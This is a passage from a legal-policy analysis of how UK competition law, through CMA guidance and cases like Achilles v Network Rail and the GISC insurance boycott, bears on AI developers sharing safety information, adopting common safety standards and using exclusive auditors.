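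By analogy, a developer that told a rival the release date of its next model would run a serious risk of breaking competition law. A rival that knows it has four more months can postpone its own launch, spend less on computing power or keep its prices high. A plan for a training run may reveal even more, because it shows future capacity and hints at how good the next model will be. A report of a vulnerability in a model already on sale reveals almost nothing of this kind.

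Many reports fall between these extremes, and often the sensitive part can come out. The table applies the CMA's approach to some likely cases.

| Information | What a rival could learn about future competition | A safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that defeats safeguards on released models | Very little | Share it promptly, without commercial comment |
| Accounts that used a model for hacking | Very little, if customer details are limited | Share only what identifies the attacker |
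| A dangerous ability found in an unreleased model | What the model can do, and perhaps that it will be late | Describe the danger and the test, leaving out the model and its schedule |
| A planned release date | When competition will increase | Do not share it |
| The size and timing of a training run | Future capacity and capability | Do not share it with rivals |

The CMA's guidance includes an example much like an AI developer warning its rivals about accounts used for hacking. A brand owner finds counterfeit goods on a social media platform and asks the platform to pass the seller's details to other platforms, so that the seller cannot simply move to one of them. Given this aim, the CMA does not regard the sharing as a restriction by object, and it thinks the details are unlikely to be competitively sensitive. The platforms should still share only what they need to identify the counterfeiter,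 and should document the exchanges.

In another example, competitors who expect stricter regulation meet to agree a lobbying position and compare the regulated characteristics of their existing products. This is lawful as long as the information is historic and does not reveal anyone's plans. If they go on to discuss future products, they may reach an understanding that nobody will do better than the regulations require, which the CMA treats as a restriction by object. Developers preparing a joint response to a proposed AI law could easily move from discussing existing products to discussing future ones.

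The CMA found that Balmoral Tanks, a maker of water tanks, had broken the law by exchanging information with competitors at a single meeting in July 2012, and the CAT and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. A company that stays silent at such a meeting is still presumed to have acted on what it heard, unless it objects clearly or reports the disclosure to the authorities. A safety researcher who hears a competitor's launch date at a workshop should therefore object at once, leave if the discussion continues, and make sure the minutes record the objection and any departure.

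#### Sharing through a third party

Developers cannot escape these rules by sending information through somebody else. Competition lawyers call this arrangement "hub and spoke": the third party is the hub, and the competitors are the spokes. The CMA assesses each participant separately:

- The company that supplies the information is liable if it intended or agreed, even tacitly, that the hub would pass it to competitors. It is also liable if it could reasonably have foreseen that the hub would do so for an anti-competitive purpose, and accepted the risk.
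- The company that receives the information is liable if it knew of the anti-competitive aim and meant to contribute to it.
- The hub can be liable too, even if it does not compete in the market, if it meant to help and knew what the others were doing or could have foreseen it.

Under the commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026, outside evaluators will have access similar to an employee's, so an evaluator who works inside both companies may know both release schedules. Taking a testing method from one company to the other is harmless, but telling one company that the other won't be ready until spring could involve the evaluator and both companies in an infringement.

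But an independent intermediary is one of the best safeguards when used properly. It can collect full reports in confidence, remove commercially sensitive information and share the rest. A consultancy could do this, as could the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models.

#### Which safeguards work for AI

The CMA also recommends clean teams, which are small groups of employees who take no part in commercial decisions and are bound by strict confidentiality. A clean team could receive the technical details of a rival's vulnerability and tell its company's engineers only what to fix. This would be harder at a developer where the same people study safety and decide when to release a model.

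Delaying the release of information makes it less sensitive, because old plans reveal little about future conduct. In some past cases the European Commission treated company data more than a year old as historic. AI data probably age faster, since a leading model may be out of date within months. Delay suits incident statistics much better than vulnerability reports, which recipients need before attackers exploit the weaknesses.

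Aggregation also has limits as a safeguard. A yearly count of incidents across the industry normally hides which company had them, but with only six developers and one widely discussed failure, everyone can guess. The CMA warns that even aggregated data can help companies collude in a very tight and stable market. Frontier AI has few competitors, but the market is not at all stable, and frequent disruptive innovation makes collusion harder, which counts somewhat in the developers' favour.

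Developers must also consider who is left out. If the leading developers share information that everyone needs to compete but withhold it from smaller companies, they may drive those companies out of the market. In its example of a scheme to address shortages of medical products, the CMA suggests opening the scheme to every manufacturer, whether or not it belongs to the trade association, and ending it once the shortage is no longer urgent. A vulnerability-sharing scheme should likewise admit any developer that can keep the reports secure. That condition is easy to justify, unlike a rule that admits only the six largest developers.

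#### Public statements

Information is usually safer to disclose publicly, because customers can use it too, but public statements can still be risky. The CMA advises companies not to announce strategic steps that depend on what their competitors do. Its example is a chief executive who says on an earnings call that her company would follow any price increase its rivals announced. If the rivals respond, all the companies may have taken part in a concerted practice.

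In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That statement has an uncomfortably similar structure, although it concerned safety rather than prices and gave no date. A cautious developer would announce what it will do itself, without mentioning its rivals.

### Agreement C: a common safety standard

The CMA is generally favourable to standards, which can improve quality and safety and make products easier to compare. It offers developers what it calls a "soft safe harbour". An agreement on a standard will normally fall outside Chapter I if it meets these conditions:

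- All competitors in the affected markets can take part in choosing the standard.
- The procedure is transparent, so that interested parties can follow planned, current and finished work in good time.
- Nobody has an obligation to comply.
- Anyone can have access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

**Open participation** would require the Frontier Model Forum to let non-members take part if it wrote the standard. In 2025 it had six members, which did not include xAI or Mistral. The CMA accepts that a small group may begin the work to progress quickly, provided that all competitors can get involved at the major milestones. The Forum could therefore write a first draft alone, but should involve other developers before adopting the final version.

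Transparency should be easy enough, but access is more complicated for AI than for a plug. If the test questions were public, developers could train their models to pass them, and some questions would themselves contain dangerous information. Fair access would then have to mean access to whoever runs the test, along with a clear description of what the test measures and how to pass. Developers should also be wary of giving one laboratory the exclusive right to test, because the CMA thinks exclusivity may restrict competition. The parties can sometimes justify it for a limited period, for instance to let the laboratory recover its start-up costs. The laboratory's fees should be reasonable and proportionate to the cost of testing.

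A standard can also restrict competition through its content. In one CMA example, the members of a standards body write a safety specification that excludes a newcomer's product. They have no objective reason to exclude it, and the body's own technical committee has recognised that it performs just as well. An AI standard might do the same by requiring developers to keep their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret. This would exclude every company that lets users download its models, including any that could show it had controlled the same risk in another way. A standard that sets a level of safety and lets each company decide how to reach it avoids the problem. Before adopting a secrecy rule, developers would need evidence that no method can make a downloadable model safe enough.

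#### The problem with a binding standard

Agreement C fails the condition that nobody is obliged to comply, because its parties promise not to release a model until it meets the standard. It therefore falls outside the safe harbour and needs individual assessment, but it is not automatically unlawful. The CMA says that the risk to competition is significantly greater if the parties may make only products that comply, and that such an agreement could in some circumstances be a restriction by object. The CMA relies on an old European Commission decision about video recorders, in which manufacturers that adopted Philips's system had agreed not to make any other.

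The same guidance weakens the developers' fallback under section 9. According to the CMA, terms that make a standard binding on an industry are in principle not indispensable. Philips's partners could have followed its standard whenever they made equipment for its system and still been free to make other systems. Safety differs in that a single unsafe AI model might endanger everybody, whereas a video recorder that uses another system does not endanger the owners of the first. The words "in principle" leave room for this argument, but the developers would still have to prove that a voluntary standard would not work.

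Developers would increase their legal risk if they tried to impose a shared standard on outsiders. The CMA gives the example of a national association of manufacturers that sets a standard and pressures others not to sell products that fail it. It classifies this as a restriction by object. If the leading AI developers jointly pressed cloud companies to refuse customers whose models had not met the standard, they would risk the same classification, even if their concern about those models was sincere.

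A voluntary version of Agreement C could fit within the safe harbour. The developers would write the standard together in an open process, and an independent laboratory would certify any model that passed. Each company would decide for itself whether to apply. A company could also promise its customers, without consulting its rivals, that it would release only certified models. Customers could then choose certified models, and companies without a certificate would have to explain why. How much this would improve safety depends on whether customers would reject a better model because it had no certificate.

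## Has safety ever justified a restriction of competition in the UK?

Safety has not justified a restriction of competition in any of the three UK cases closest to what AI developers have proposed. These cases concern insurance brokers, railway contractors and the recycling of old cars. The insurers and the railway operator defended their rules as protection for the public and lost. The carmakers settled without testing such a defence. A tribunal might still accept a safety rule that avoided the same faults.

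### Two ways to argue safety

Companies can raise safety under section 9, where they must prove its four conditions. Before that stage, they can argue that the restriction falls outside Chapter I altogether because it is part of pursuing a legitimate objective. The EU Court of Justice accepted this argument in *Wouters* (2002), which concerned a rule that stopped members of the Dutch bar from forming partnerships with accountants. It applied the same reasoning to the Olympic anti-doping rules in 2006. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's judgment in *Achilles Information Limited v Network Rail Infrastructure Limited* (2019) summarises the test. The restriction must be intended to achieve a legitimate objective, be inherent in pursuing that objective, and go no further than necessary.

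For AI developers, this argument has an advantage over section 9 because the objective need not be commercial or good for competition, and there is no separate condition that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. Benefits to people who don't buy AI could therefore count, though they probably could not under section 9. The developers would still have the burden of proof.

In its 2023 *Superleague* judgment, the EU Court held that this argument cannot justify a restriction by object. If UK courts follow that judgment, developers whose agreement restricts competition by object could rely only on section 9.

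### A self-regulator with compulsory membership

In 1998 the government decided to repeal the statute that regulated insurance brokers and asked the industry to set its own standards. Insurers and brokers' associations responded by creating the General Insurance Standards Council (GISC). Its rules covered fair treatment of customers, protection of clients' money and handling of complaints. Treasury ministers repeatedly praised the project, and one told Parliament that the government wanted to give it "a fair wind".

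The founders doubted that every broker would join voluntarily, so Rule F42 barred members from dealing with any broker or other intermediary outside GISC unless it was acting as a member's agent. The founders argued that a single regime would protect consumers better than several schemes, and that no other method would bring everyone into it.

The Director General of Fair Trading, who then did much of the CMA's present work, cleared the rules in January 2001. He reasoned that rules which protected consumers without harming competition could not begin to harm it merely because members enforced them. Two trade associations appealed. One represented about 1,000 independent brokers and wanted to run its own system of regulation. The other represented travel agents, who sold travel insurance and already followed its code.

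In *Institute of Independent Insurance Brokers v Director General of Fair Trading* (2001), the Competition Commission Appeal Tribunal, a predecessor of the CAT, overturned the clearance. It found that Rule F42 restricted competition because insurers gave up their freedom to choose whom they dealt with and brokers lost their freedom to decide whether to join GISC. The rule bound more than 85% of the insurers active in a £27 billion market, so a broker could hardly survive outside GISC. The tribunal called the arrangement a collective boycott. At the time of the hearing, roughly 9,000 to 10,000 of about 15,000 intermediaries had not joined.

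The tribunal held that the public interest was relevant only to an exemption, which the Director General had not yet considered, so it did not decide whether GISC was a good idea. According to Insurance Times, GISC then said it would apply for an exemption. The state eventually made supervision compulsory itself when the Financial Services Authority, a statutory regulator, took over the supervision of insurance brokers in January 2005.

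The ruling on the legitimate-objective argument was soon out of date. The tribunal had relied on the opinion in *Wouters* of an Advocate General, who advises the EU Court. Five months later the Court disagreed with that opinion and allowed public-interest aims to count before the exemption stage. GISC could make that argument today, but it would still have to show that a boycott was necessary, even against travel agents who already had their own code.

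Members of the Frontier Model Forum would come very close to recreating Rule F42 if they agreed to supply computing power only to developers that joined the Forum and accepted its safety rules. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members and sell computing power to other developers. Encouragement from ministers would not protect them, as it did not protect GISC. Rules that bind only willing members are legally safer, because the tribunal distinguished between minimum standards that firms accept voluntarily and those that a group of powerful suppliers imposes on them.

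Members must also be able to leave. Under GISC's rules, a broker could not resign until it had completed its outstanding insurance business or another member had taken responsibility for it. The tribunal thought this made the restriction considerably worse. An AI safety body would have to choose between limiting resignation, which may count against it, and risking that developers leave just when the rules begin to cost them money.

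### A single approved auditor

Network Rail owns and operates most of Britain's main railway lines. Companies had to have their management systems vetted before they could send workers onto the track or operate machinery there. Network Rail accepted vetting only from RISQS, a scheme run by the Rail Safety and Standards Board, a not-for-profit industry body. Achilles, a company that had operated RISQS and its predecessor for about twenty years, pulled out of the tender for the next contracts in 2017. It then wanted to offer a rival scheme, which Network Rail refused to recognise.

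Achilles accepted that Network Rail could choose any auditor it liked for its own direct suppliers. It objected to Network Rail imposing that choice on others who needed access to the track, such as subcontractors and train companies.

Network Rail made no money from the rule, and its concern for safety was real. Seven people had died at Potters Bar in 2002 after a contractor failed to maintain points, and a runaway trailer had killed four railway workers at Tebay in 2004. Network Rail claimed eight safety benefits for a single scheme, including consistent audits, less confusion and faster circulation of safety reports. Its head of passenger and public safety feared a "race to the bottom", in which auditors lowered their standards to attract suppliers. The Chief Inspector of Railways, who worked for the independent rail regulator, also gave evidence in favour of a single scheme.

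The CAT ruled against Network Rail in July 2019. It decided that the rule was not a restriction by object, since its harm to competition was not obvious enough. But the rule did have an appreciable effect, because it shut rivals out of a significant part of the market for vetting railway suppliers. The CAT then asked whether the safety aims would be impossible to achieve without the rule. It was not persuaded that they would, for several reasons:

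- Network Rail could require every auditor to meet the same standards, check that they did, and make them connect their computer systems to RISQS at their own expense.
- Its witnesses had imagined as many as 20 competing schemes, when Achilles was likely to be the only new one.
- Other dangerous industries, including construction and Norwegian oil and gas, managed with more than one scheme.
- General statements that complexity adds risk were of little help. The CAT wanted to know what would go wrong in practice.

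Network Rail also weakened its case by not mentioning safety when it refused to recognise Achilles's scheme in May 2018. Its letter gave efficiency as the reason. The CAT did not think Network Rail had invented the safety argument, but found the omission hard to reconcile with the importance Network Rail later gave it. AI developers should therefore record their safety reasons for a restriction, and the alternatives they considered, before they adopt it.

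Section 9 did not help Network Rail either. The CAT agreed that vetting suppliers made the railway safer, but this benefit came from having an effective vetting system, whoever ran it. The only other benefit was avoiding the cost of a second scheme, which Network Rail estimated at £456,888 or more in the first year. The CAT thought a second scheme would need only one extra employee, at £65,000 to £85,000 a year, and some minor technology spending, and that competition would probably save more than that.

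The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Network Rail Infrastructure Limited v Achilles Information Limited* (Henderson and Asplin, 2020). Network Rail argued that competition law did not apply because it was acting as a safety regulator. The judges replied that Network Rail had no public regulatory function and that controlling access to the track was part of its business. They also confirmed that, once a tribunal has found a restriction unnecessary, only the benefits of that restriction count under section 9. The parties later returned to the Competition Appeal Tribunal for a trial on damages, which led to *Achilles v Network Rail* (2022).

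Network Rail did not appeal against the finding on safety, so the Court of Appeal did not rule on the legitimate-objective argument. The CAT's judgment shows that the argument is available in UK law but can be hard to win. The CAT may have applied a stricter test than *Wouters* requires. It took the word "impossible" from an EU judgment about Mastercard, which concerned restrictions that help a commercial arrangement to work. In *Wouters*, the EU Court asked whether the restriction went further than necessary. Developers could argue for this milder test where the aim is public safety. The milder test would probably not have helped Network Rail, because the CAT thought several auditors could achieve the same safety aims.

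#### What this means for an exclusive AI auditor

By analogy, a bank that buys AI models could insist that its suppliers use a particular auditor. Leading developers that agreed to recognise only one laboratory's certificates would be in a weaker position than Network Rail, because they compete with one another. They would do better to publish a standard and accept any auditor that meets it. The CAT's order against Network Rail is a useful model, because it required Network Rail to recognise equivalent schemes but allowed it to set reasonable and proportionate conditions that were objectively justified by safety.

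A single auditor might still be defensible if no second one could do the work safely. Some tests for biological-weapons risk may depend on secret information that very few organisations are allowed to hold. Every extra auditor with a copy of a model's weights also gives thieves another target. The CAT left open the possibility of limiting the number of auditors if many wanted to enter the market. But developers would need evidence of the particular danger and would have to explain why a second auditor could not, for example, work on the developer's own computers.

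### An agreement to keep quiet about good results

On 1 April 2025, the CMA announced fines totalling about £77.7 million for ten carmakers, including BMW, Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, and two trade associations. The carmakers had agreed not to advertise when their cars exceeded the legal minimum of 85% recyclability, and not to tell customers how much recycled material the cars contained. The CMA also found that carmakers had colluded to avoid paying other companies to recycle customers' scrap cars. Mercedes-Benz had also taken part but was not fined because it reported the arrangement.

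The carmakers might have argued that competing claims about recycling would confuse buyers, or that manufacturers should concentrate on meeting the legal standard. No tribunal considered a public-interest defence, because the companies admitted the infringement and settled in return for lower fines. The decision is therefore weaker authority than a contested judgment. The CMA objected that buyers who cared about the environment could not compare the cars properly, and that manufacturers had less reason to improve them. In 2021, the European Commission had taken a similar view of carmakers that agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

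An AI equivalent would be an agreement to announce only that a model had passed a common safety test, without saying by how much. Suppose the standard allows a model's safeguards to fail in 5% of attacks. One developer gets the rate down to 0.5%, while its rivals only just pass. If none of them may publish the figure, customers cannot reward the safer company, and it has less reason to pay for further improvements. The developers might say they wanted to keep safety out of marketing, or to stop companies training their models to do well on the test. But they could pursue either aim without banning publication, by agreeing on how to measure the failure rate, keeping the test questions secret and leaving each company free to publish its score.

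An agreement not to publish working instructions for defeating a safeguard would remove little or no competition, and its purpose would be to keep those instructions from attackers. It should cover only the instructions, so that developers can still tell customers how often the safeguard fails.

### Is frontier AI different?

The best argument that AI is different is that if a developer picks its own auditor, nobody in Network Rail's position checks the auditor's work. The CAT was not worried about lenient auditors because it expected Network Rail to monitor them. Network Rail had its own legal duties, had paid large fines after fatal accidents, and sometimes inspected contractors' equipment itself. A bad AI audit could also harm people far beyond the developer's customers, perhaps irreversibly. And commercial pressure to release models quickly is part of the danger, so more competition could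 make it worse.

Everyone in *Achilles* agreed that poor safety checks on the railway could lead to deaths, but the CAT's main question was still whether having only one auditor made the railway safer. Preventing a larger disaster is a weightier objective, but AI developers would still have to show that they could not achieve it with a less restrictive rule.

The lack of a supervisor is a stronger argument, but it justifies creating a supervisor, not a monopoly. Developers could set up an independent body to accredit auditors and repeat a sample of their tests, and several auditors could then compete under it. The insurance case also suggests that a gap in regulation is not enough, because the tribunal treated GISC's boycott as a restriction of competition even though GISC was filling such a gap at the government's request.

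The argument about commercial pressure is the strongest, but it supports some rules much better than others. An exclusive auditor does little to slow a race between developers. A minimum testing period, like the sixty days in the earlier version of Agreement C, would stop developers from cutting their tests short. The benefit would then come from the restriction itself. Network Rail failed to prove this link in its own case, and developers would still need evidence of it in theirs.

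A rule that directly limits competition is more likely to be a restriction by object, and if UK courts follow *Superleague*, the legitimate-objective argument would not be available for such a restriction. A minimum testing period is less likely to be a restriction by object than a limit on what developers may build, because it leaves them more to compete on.

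## Could the CMA's climate guidance be a model for AI safety?

Since October 2023, the CMA has relaxed the fair-share condition for competitors that cooperate against climate change, letting them count the benefits to everyone in the UK, including people who never buy their products. AI developers with a safety agreement would want the same concession, because many of the people they hope to protect may not be customers of any AI company. The concession doesn't cover AI safety agreements, though some of the CMA's reasons for it would apply to them too.

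### Which green agreements are harmless

The concession is part of the CMA's Green Agreements Guidance, which covers agreements between competitors to reduce environmental harm from economic activity. Sidley's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) points out that the guidance does not cover agreements with broader social aims, such as better working conditions. AI developers could therefore rely on the concession if they agreed to run their data centres on low-carbon electricity, but not if they agreed to stop their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon.

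Many green agreements need no exemption because they don't appreciably restrict competition. According to the CMA's *Green agreements guidance*, a summary for businesses, these include agreements to:

- change the companies' internal conduct, for example by banning single-use plastic in their offices
- run a joint campaign to raise awareness
- set non-binding targets for the whole industry
- carry out a project that none of the companies could manage alone
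- take part in a green standard, or phase out unsustainable products.

An agreement that covers less than 10% of the market is also unlikely to cause concern, unless it disguises something like price-fixing.

The CMA's *Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (February 2023) explains the conditions that apply to some of these categories. Competitors may phase out a product if prices do not rise appreciably and customers still have enough choice. The conditions for standards resemble those of the soft safe harbour, but every company must also remain free to exceed the standard's minimum. The draft's example is a logo for books printed on recycled paper. A publisher must follow the rules for any book that carries the logo, but it can print other books without it.

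The voluntary version of Agreement C would work like the logo. The binding version would still need an exemption, but the draft was a little more open than the CMA's general guidance, because it let companies that agree not to operate outside a standard try to prove what this gains over a voluntary standard.

The CMA also distinguishes between two kinds of boycott. If competing buyers agree to purchase only from sustainable suppliers, the CMA will normally examine the effects, because the buyers want to remove a kind of product from the supply chain, whereas companies that boycott a competitor to drive it out restrict competition by object. By analogy, hospitals that agreed to buy only certified AI models would be in a better legal position than developers that tried to cut off an uncertified rival.

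### How green agreements qualify for exemption

A green agreement that does restrict competition must meet the same four conditions of section 9 as any other.

The CMA accepts that reducing a harm the market has failed to address is a benefit, even if the product works no better than before. The benefit may lie far in the future, but it must be concrete and verifiable, and the companies must explain how likely it is and when they expect it.

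In assessing whether an agreement is indispensable, the CMA relies heavily on what it calls the "first-mover disadvantage". If a cleaner material makes a product much more expensive, a manufacturer that switches alone will lose customers to its rivals. So none of them switches, even though all might be willing to do so together. An agreement can solve this problem. But where enough customers will pay for the greener product, the CMA expects companies to compete to supply it.

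Customers can receive their fair share directly, from a better product, or indirectly, because they value what the product does for others. In the CMA's example, furniture makers agree to stop using unsustainable wood, and prices rise. Buyers may think the higher price is worth paying to avoid contributing to deforestation, and the companies can use surveys to show this. AI developers could already try this argument, without any special rule, by asking subscribers how much they would pay for models that are less useful to terrorists. Their answers may be a poor guide to what they would really pay.

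The last condition became stricter between the draft and the final guidance, changing from "some" remaining competition to "meaningful" competition, according to Dolmans, Holland and colleagues (2023) in *UK CMA Publishes Green Agreements Guidance*. The CMA also clarified that companies can meet the condition even if they eliminate competition for a limited time. This would help a standard that delays each model by sixty days meet the condition.

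For AI safety, the indispensability and fair share conditions are hard to satisfy together. Developers can most easily show that they need to cooperate against dangers that their customers won't pay to prevent, such as attacks on strangers. But protecting strangers does little for the customers, who must receive a fair share of the benefits. If customers value a safeguard, its benefit to them counts, but developers could then compete to offer it, which makes it harder to show that they need to cooperate. The climate rule removes much of this difficulty.

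### Why climate agreements may count everybody

A "climate change agreement" is a green agreement that helps to combat climate change, for example by phasing out a production process that emits carbon dioxide. For these agreements, the CMA considers "the totality of the climate change benefits to all UK consumers" (final guidance, quoted by Sidley). If delivery companies agree to switch to electric vans and charge more for parcels, they can count the full benefit of lower emissions to UK consumers. For other environmental benefits, such as cleaner rivers, they could count only the part that goes to their own customers or to a group that substantially overlaps with them.

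Companies must still show that the agreement meets or exceeds a legal requirement or a well-established target, such as the goals of the Paris Agreement. Only benefits to the UK count, but the CMA presumes that UK consumers benefit when emissions fall abroad. If an agreement helps both the climate and wildlife, the companies must assess the two benefits separately and apply the generous rule only to the climate benefit.

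The CMA said it treated climate change as a special case because of the size of the risk, the need for urgent action, public concern, the UK's binding commitments, and the immeasurable long-term effects of passing certain tipping points. In the draft, it added that the usual rule would have perverse results, because a company afraid of being the first to switch would keep burning fossil fuels.

The CMA explains in a footnote to the draft why it did not go further. The usual rule stops companies from trading competition against other public policy goals and leaving some consumers worse off. Without that rule, almost any cartel could claim to serve a good cause, and the CMA would have to decide how much weight each cause deserved.

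The CMA also had to explain why the climate rule is consistent with *Sainsbury's v Mastercard*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let benefits to cardholders offset harm to shops. In its draft guidance, the CMA argued that shops and cardholders were essentially separate groups, whereas society as a whole includes the customers who pay more. That argument would apply equally well to preventing an AI disaster. But it shows only that these customers receive some of the benefit, and they could still lose more than they gain.

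Perhaps for this reason, the CMA added that it would not prioritise enforcement against climate agreements that followed its guidance "in any event". That promise covers only the CMA's own conduct and can't change the law that a court would apply if a customer sued.

### What the climate rule would change for AI

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on whose benefits count. Suppose a safety agreement delays new models, costing their UK users £400 million, but reduces the chance of a disaster that would cost the UK £50 billion.

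If the benefits to everyone in the UK count, the agreement breaks even when it lowers the probability of the disaster by 0.8 percentage points, because 0.8% of £50 billion is £400 million. If only the benefits to the models' users count, and they would bear 30% of the loss, the relevant loss is £15 billion, and the agreement must lower the probability by about 2.7 percentage points to break even.

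The second requirement may be impossible to meet. If the probability of the disaster starts at 2%, no agreement can lower it by 2.7 points. Removing the risk completely would be worth only £300 million to users, less than they pay. Under the climate rule, lowering the risk from 2% to 1.2% would be enough.

Users would lose overall, however, because they would pay £400 million for protection worth £120 million to them, while everyone else received £280 million of protection free. The courts may well decide that *Sainsbury's* forbids this. Someone who thinks governments should tax polluters may not find it unfair, since the users of a dangerous product would be paying to reduce the danger to others. But companies would be imposing the charge without a vote in Parliament.

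The first of two important assumptions is that users would bear only 30% of the loss. As more people use AI, that share will rise, and the climate rule will make less difference. If users bore 80% of the loss, the agreement would break even at a reduction of one percentage point without any special rule.

The other assumption is that only users bear the costs. If benefits to non-users count, then costs to them should count too. A delay to better models might also delay a medical discovery, which would harm patients whether or not they used AI. If those wider costs came to £600 million, the total would be £1 billion, and the agreement would have to lower the probability by two points even if the climate rule applied and everyone's benefits counted.

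### The open door

The guidance also created a way for businesses, trade associations and charities to ask the CMA for informal guidance when they are unsure about a proposed green agreement. The CMA expects applicants to assess the agreement themselves first and to apply at an early stage. It then conducts what it calls a light-touch review and normally publishes a summary.

If the CMA raises no concerns, or the parties deal with those it raises, it does not expect to take enforcement action. If it later finds an infringement, it will not fine the parties or seek to disqualify their directors unless the parties withheld important information. The parties must keep the agreement under review, and the CMA can withdraw this protection for the future if they do not make changes it requires. The advice is not a ruling that the agreement is lawful.

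#### Fairtrade and the supermarkets

The first published example concerned a plan by the Fairtrade Foundation. Supermarkets would commit to buying extra Fairtrade bananas, coffee or cocoa from selected producers for three to five years. Fairtrade expected the producers to use this security to invest in greener farming.

In November 2023 the CMA (2023) replied that it did not expect to take action. The supermarkets would still set their own shop prices and choose their own ranges. The plan would cover less than 10% of UK cocoa imports, less than 5% of coffee and less than 15% of bananas. The commitments on volume and duration limited the supermarkets' freedom, but the plan probably could not work without them. Since the CMA expected no appreciable restriction of competition, it did not need to consider section 9.

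The CMA added that the plan might have other benefits for banana farmers, but that these were outside the scope of its open-door policy. If the policy excludes those benefits, it is hard to see how it could cover protection from AI. The CMA also warned that its assurance would lapse if the plan grew to cover a material part of the market. That would be a problem for an AI safety scheme, which is more useful the more developers join.

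#### WWF-UK and net-zero targets

The environmental charity WWF-UK asked about a more ambitious plan. Under the plan, supermarkets with about 60% of the UK grocery market would require suppliers responsible for at least 80% of their supply-chain emissions to set science-based net-zero targets, up from 50% in an earlier commitment. Suppliers that set targets might get better payment terms, and those that refused might lose their contracts.

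The CMA (2024) decided that this was not a restriction by object, because the supermarkets would not be sharing markets, limiting production or trying to harm competitors outside the plan. It could not rule out some harm to competition between suppliers, since a few might face high costs or leave the market, but it thought the risk of significant harm was low. It then considered section 9 anyway:

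- **Benefits.** WWF-UK's estimates implied that the plan might prevent an extra 7 million tonnes of emissions a year by 2030. The CMA priced these using the Treasury's values for carbon, between £147 and £442 a tonne, which gave an annual benefit of £1.1 billion to £3.3 billion. It warned that the true figure was probably lower, because some suppliers would have cut emissions anyway and others would miss their targets.
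- **Fair share.** The CMA counted the climate benefits to all UK consumers. Since it expected little harm, it thought the benefits would probably be at least as large.
- **Indispensability.** Supermarkets share many suppliers, which struggle when each customer makes a different request. Earlier efforts by individual supermarkets had had mixed success. The CMA approved of leaving each supermarket to choose its own suppliers and penalties, because the plan did not require them to agree on these.
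- **Remaining competition.** The supermarkets would continue to compete on price and quality, and suppliers responsible for up to 20% of emissions could carry on without a target.

The first of these points would encourage AI developers. The CMA repeated that the law requires "cogent empirical evidence", but accepted a rough estimate as a credible reason to think the plan could qualify. However, it was deciding only whether to expect enforcement action, so a court might well require more evidence. The CMA also did not consult any suppliers, although they would bear most of the direct costs.

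The review took almost a year. WWF-UK applied on 29 March 2023, while the CMA was still working on the final guidance, and received its answer on 19 March 2024. During that time the CMA sent two requests for information, held three calls and asked further questions. AI developers might replace the models covered by their agreement within a year.

#### Guidance since 2024

In March 2025, the CMA next advised on a plan by the Builders Merchants Federation to recommend a single provider for checking the industry's supply chains, according to Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on environmental cooperation*. AI developers would be doing something similar if they recommended one safety auditor. This would be milder than Network Rail's policy of accepting only one provider.

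The CMA gave its fourth piece of advice to 3Keel, which runs a scheme for businesses to pay jointly for greener farming. Macfarlanes' *Narrowing the LENs* describes this as the first case to involve a commercial intermediary that organises joint buying and selling and issues guide prices, and asks whether the CMA missed an opportunity. The CMA had issued four pieces of advice by early 2026, a modest number for a policy meant to encourage cooperation across the economy.

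The CMA had not revised the guidance by March 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that the CMA's annual plan that month promised more action on environmental agreements and on helping businesses collaborate in ways that promote growth, particularly in eight priority sectors. One of these sectors is digital and technologies, which includes AI. But an agreement to release models more slowly would fit poorly with a policy of promoting growth.

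### How far the analogy holds

The best reason to compare climate change and AI safety is the first-mover disadvantage, which closely resembles the competitive pressure that "Pacing the Frontier" describes. In both cases, the harm also spreads far beyond the companies' customers, and it may be too late to act by the time there is proof.

The benefits of climate agreements, however, can be measured in a common unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne does the same damage to the climate whatever its source, and the Treasury publishes a price for it, so the CMA could convert WWF-UK's estimate into pounds by simple multiplication. AI developers can count how often their safeguards fail, but they have no similar way to put a price on those failures. Nobody publishes an agreed price for a small reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree by large factors about the probability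 itself.

The UK also has a law requiring it to reach net zero emissions by 2050, so Parliament, and not the CMA or the supermarkets, has decided how far emissions should fall. The Treasury's carbon values are designed to be consistent with the country's targets, so they do not depend on estimating how much of the world's climate damage will happen in Britain. No UK statute sets a comparable limit on the risk from AI. The government signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2024, but that treaty contains no number that the CMA could measure a safety agreement against.

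There are far fewer AI developers than supermarkets and food suppliers, and a safety agreement would restrict a more central part of their business. WWF-UK's plan left supermarkets free to compete on almost everything that shoppers notice, whereas an agreement to delay new models would limit competition on quality and speed. The CMA approved WWF-UK's plan largely because it expected little harm to competition, so it has not yet shown how it would weigh a large, certain harm against a large, uncertain benefit, as an important AI safety agreement would probably require.

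Many of the benefits would also go to people abroad, whom the CMA does not count. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because if developers delay a model worldwide, most of the harm from the delay falls abroad too. But developers would have no equivalent of the presumption that lower emissions anywhere help the UK. They would have to show how a safeguard on a model used in Brazil protects people in Britain, which would be easier if the safeguard helps prevent a pandemic than if it helps prevent local fraud.

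### Should the CMA extend the climate rule?

Some respondents to the CMA's 2023 draft guidance thought its climate approach was too narrow. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb wanted the CMA to extend the approach to all agreements to address major environmental harm with worldwide effects, including biodiversity loss, and to count costs and benefits worldwide. Frontier Economics' *The CMA's Draft Guidance on Environmental Sustainability Agreements* (2023) proposed using the approach for all environmental agreements. The Dutch competition authority had already drafted a similar rule for environmental damage in general.

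The CMA kept the approach limited to climate agreements but said it would keep that limit under review. Dolmans and colleagues, who work at Cleary Gottlieb, then argued that the principles could apply beyond the environment, to other agreements that overcome a market failure or a first-mover disadvantage. They had the UN's development goals in mind, not AI, but there is no obvious reason why their argument would exclude AI. If the size and irreversibility of a harm justify counting the benefits to everyone, it is hard to explain why an engineered pandemic should be treated differently from emissions.

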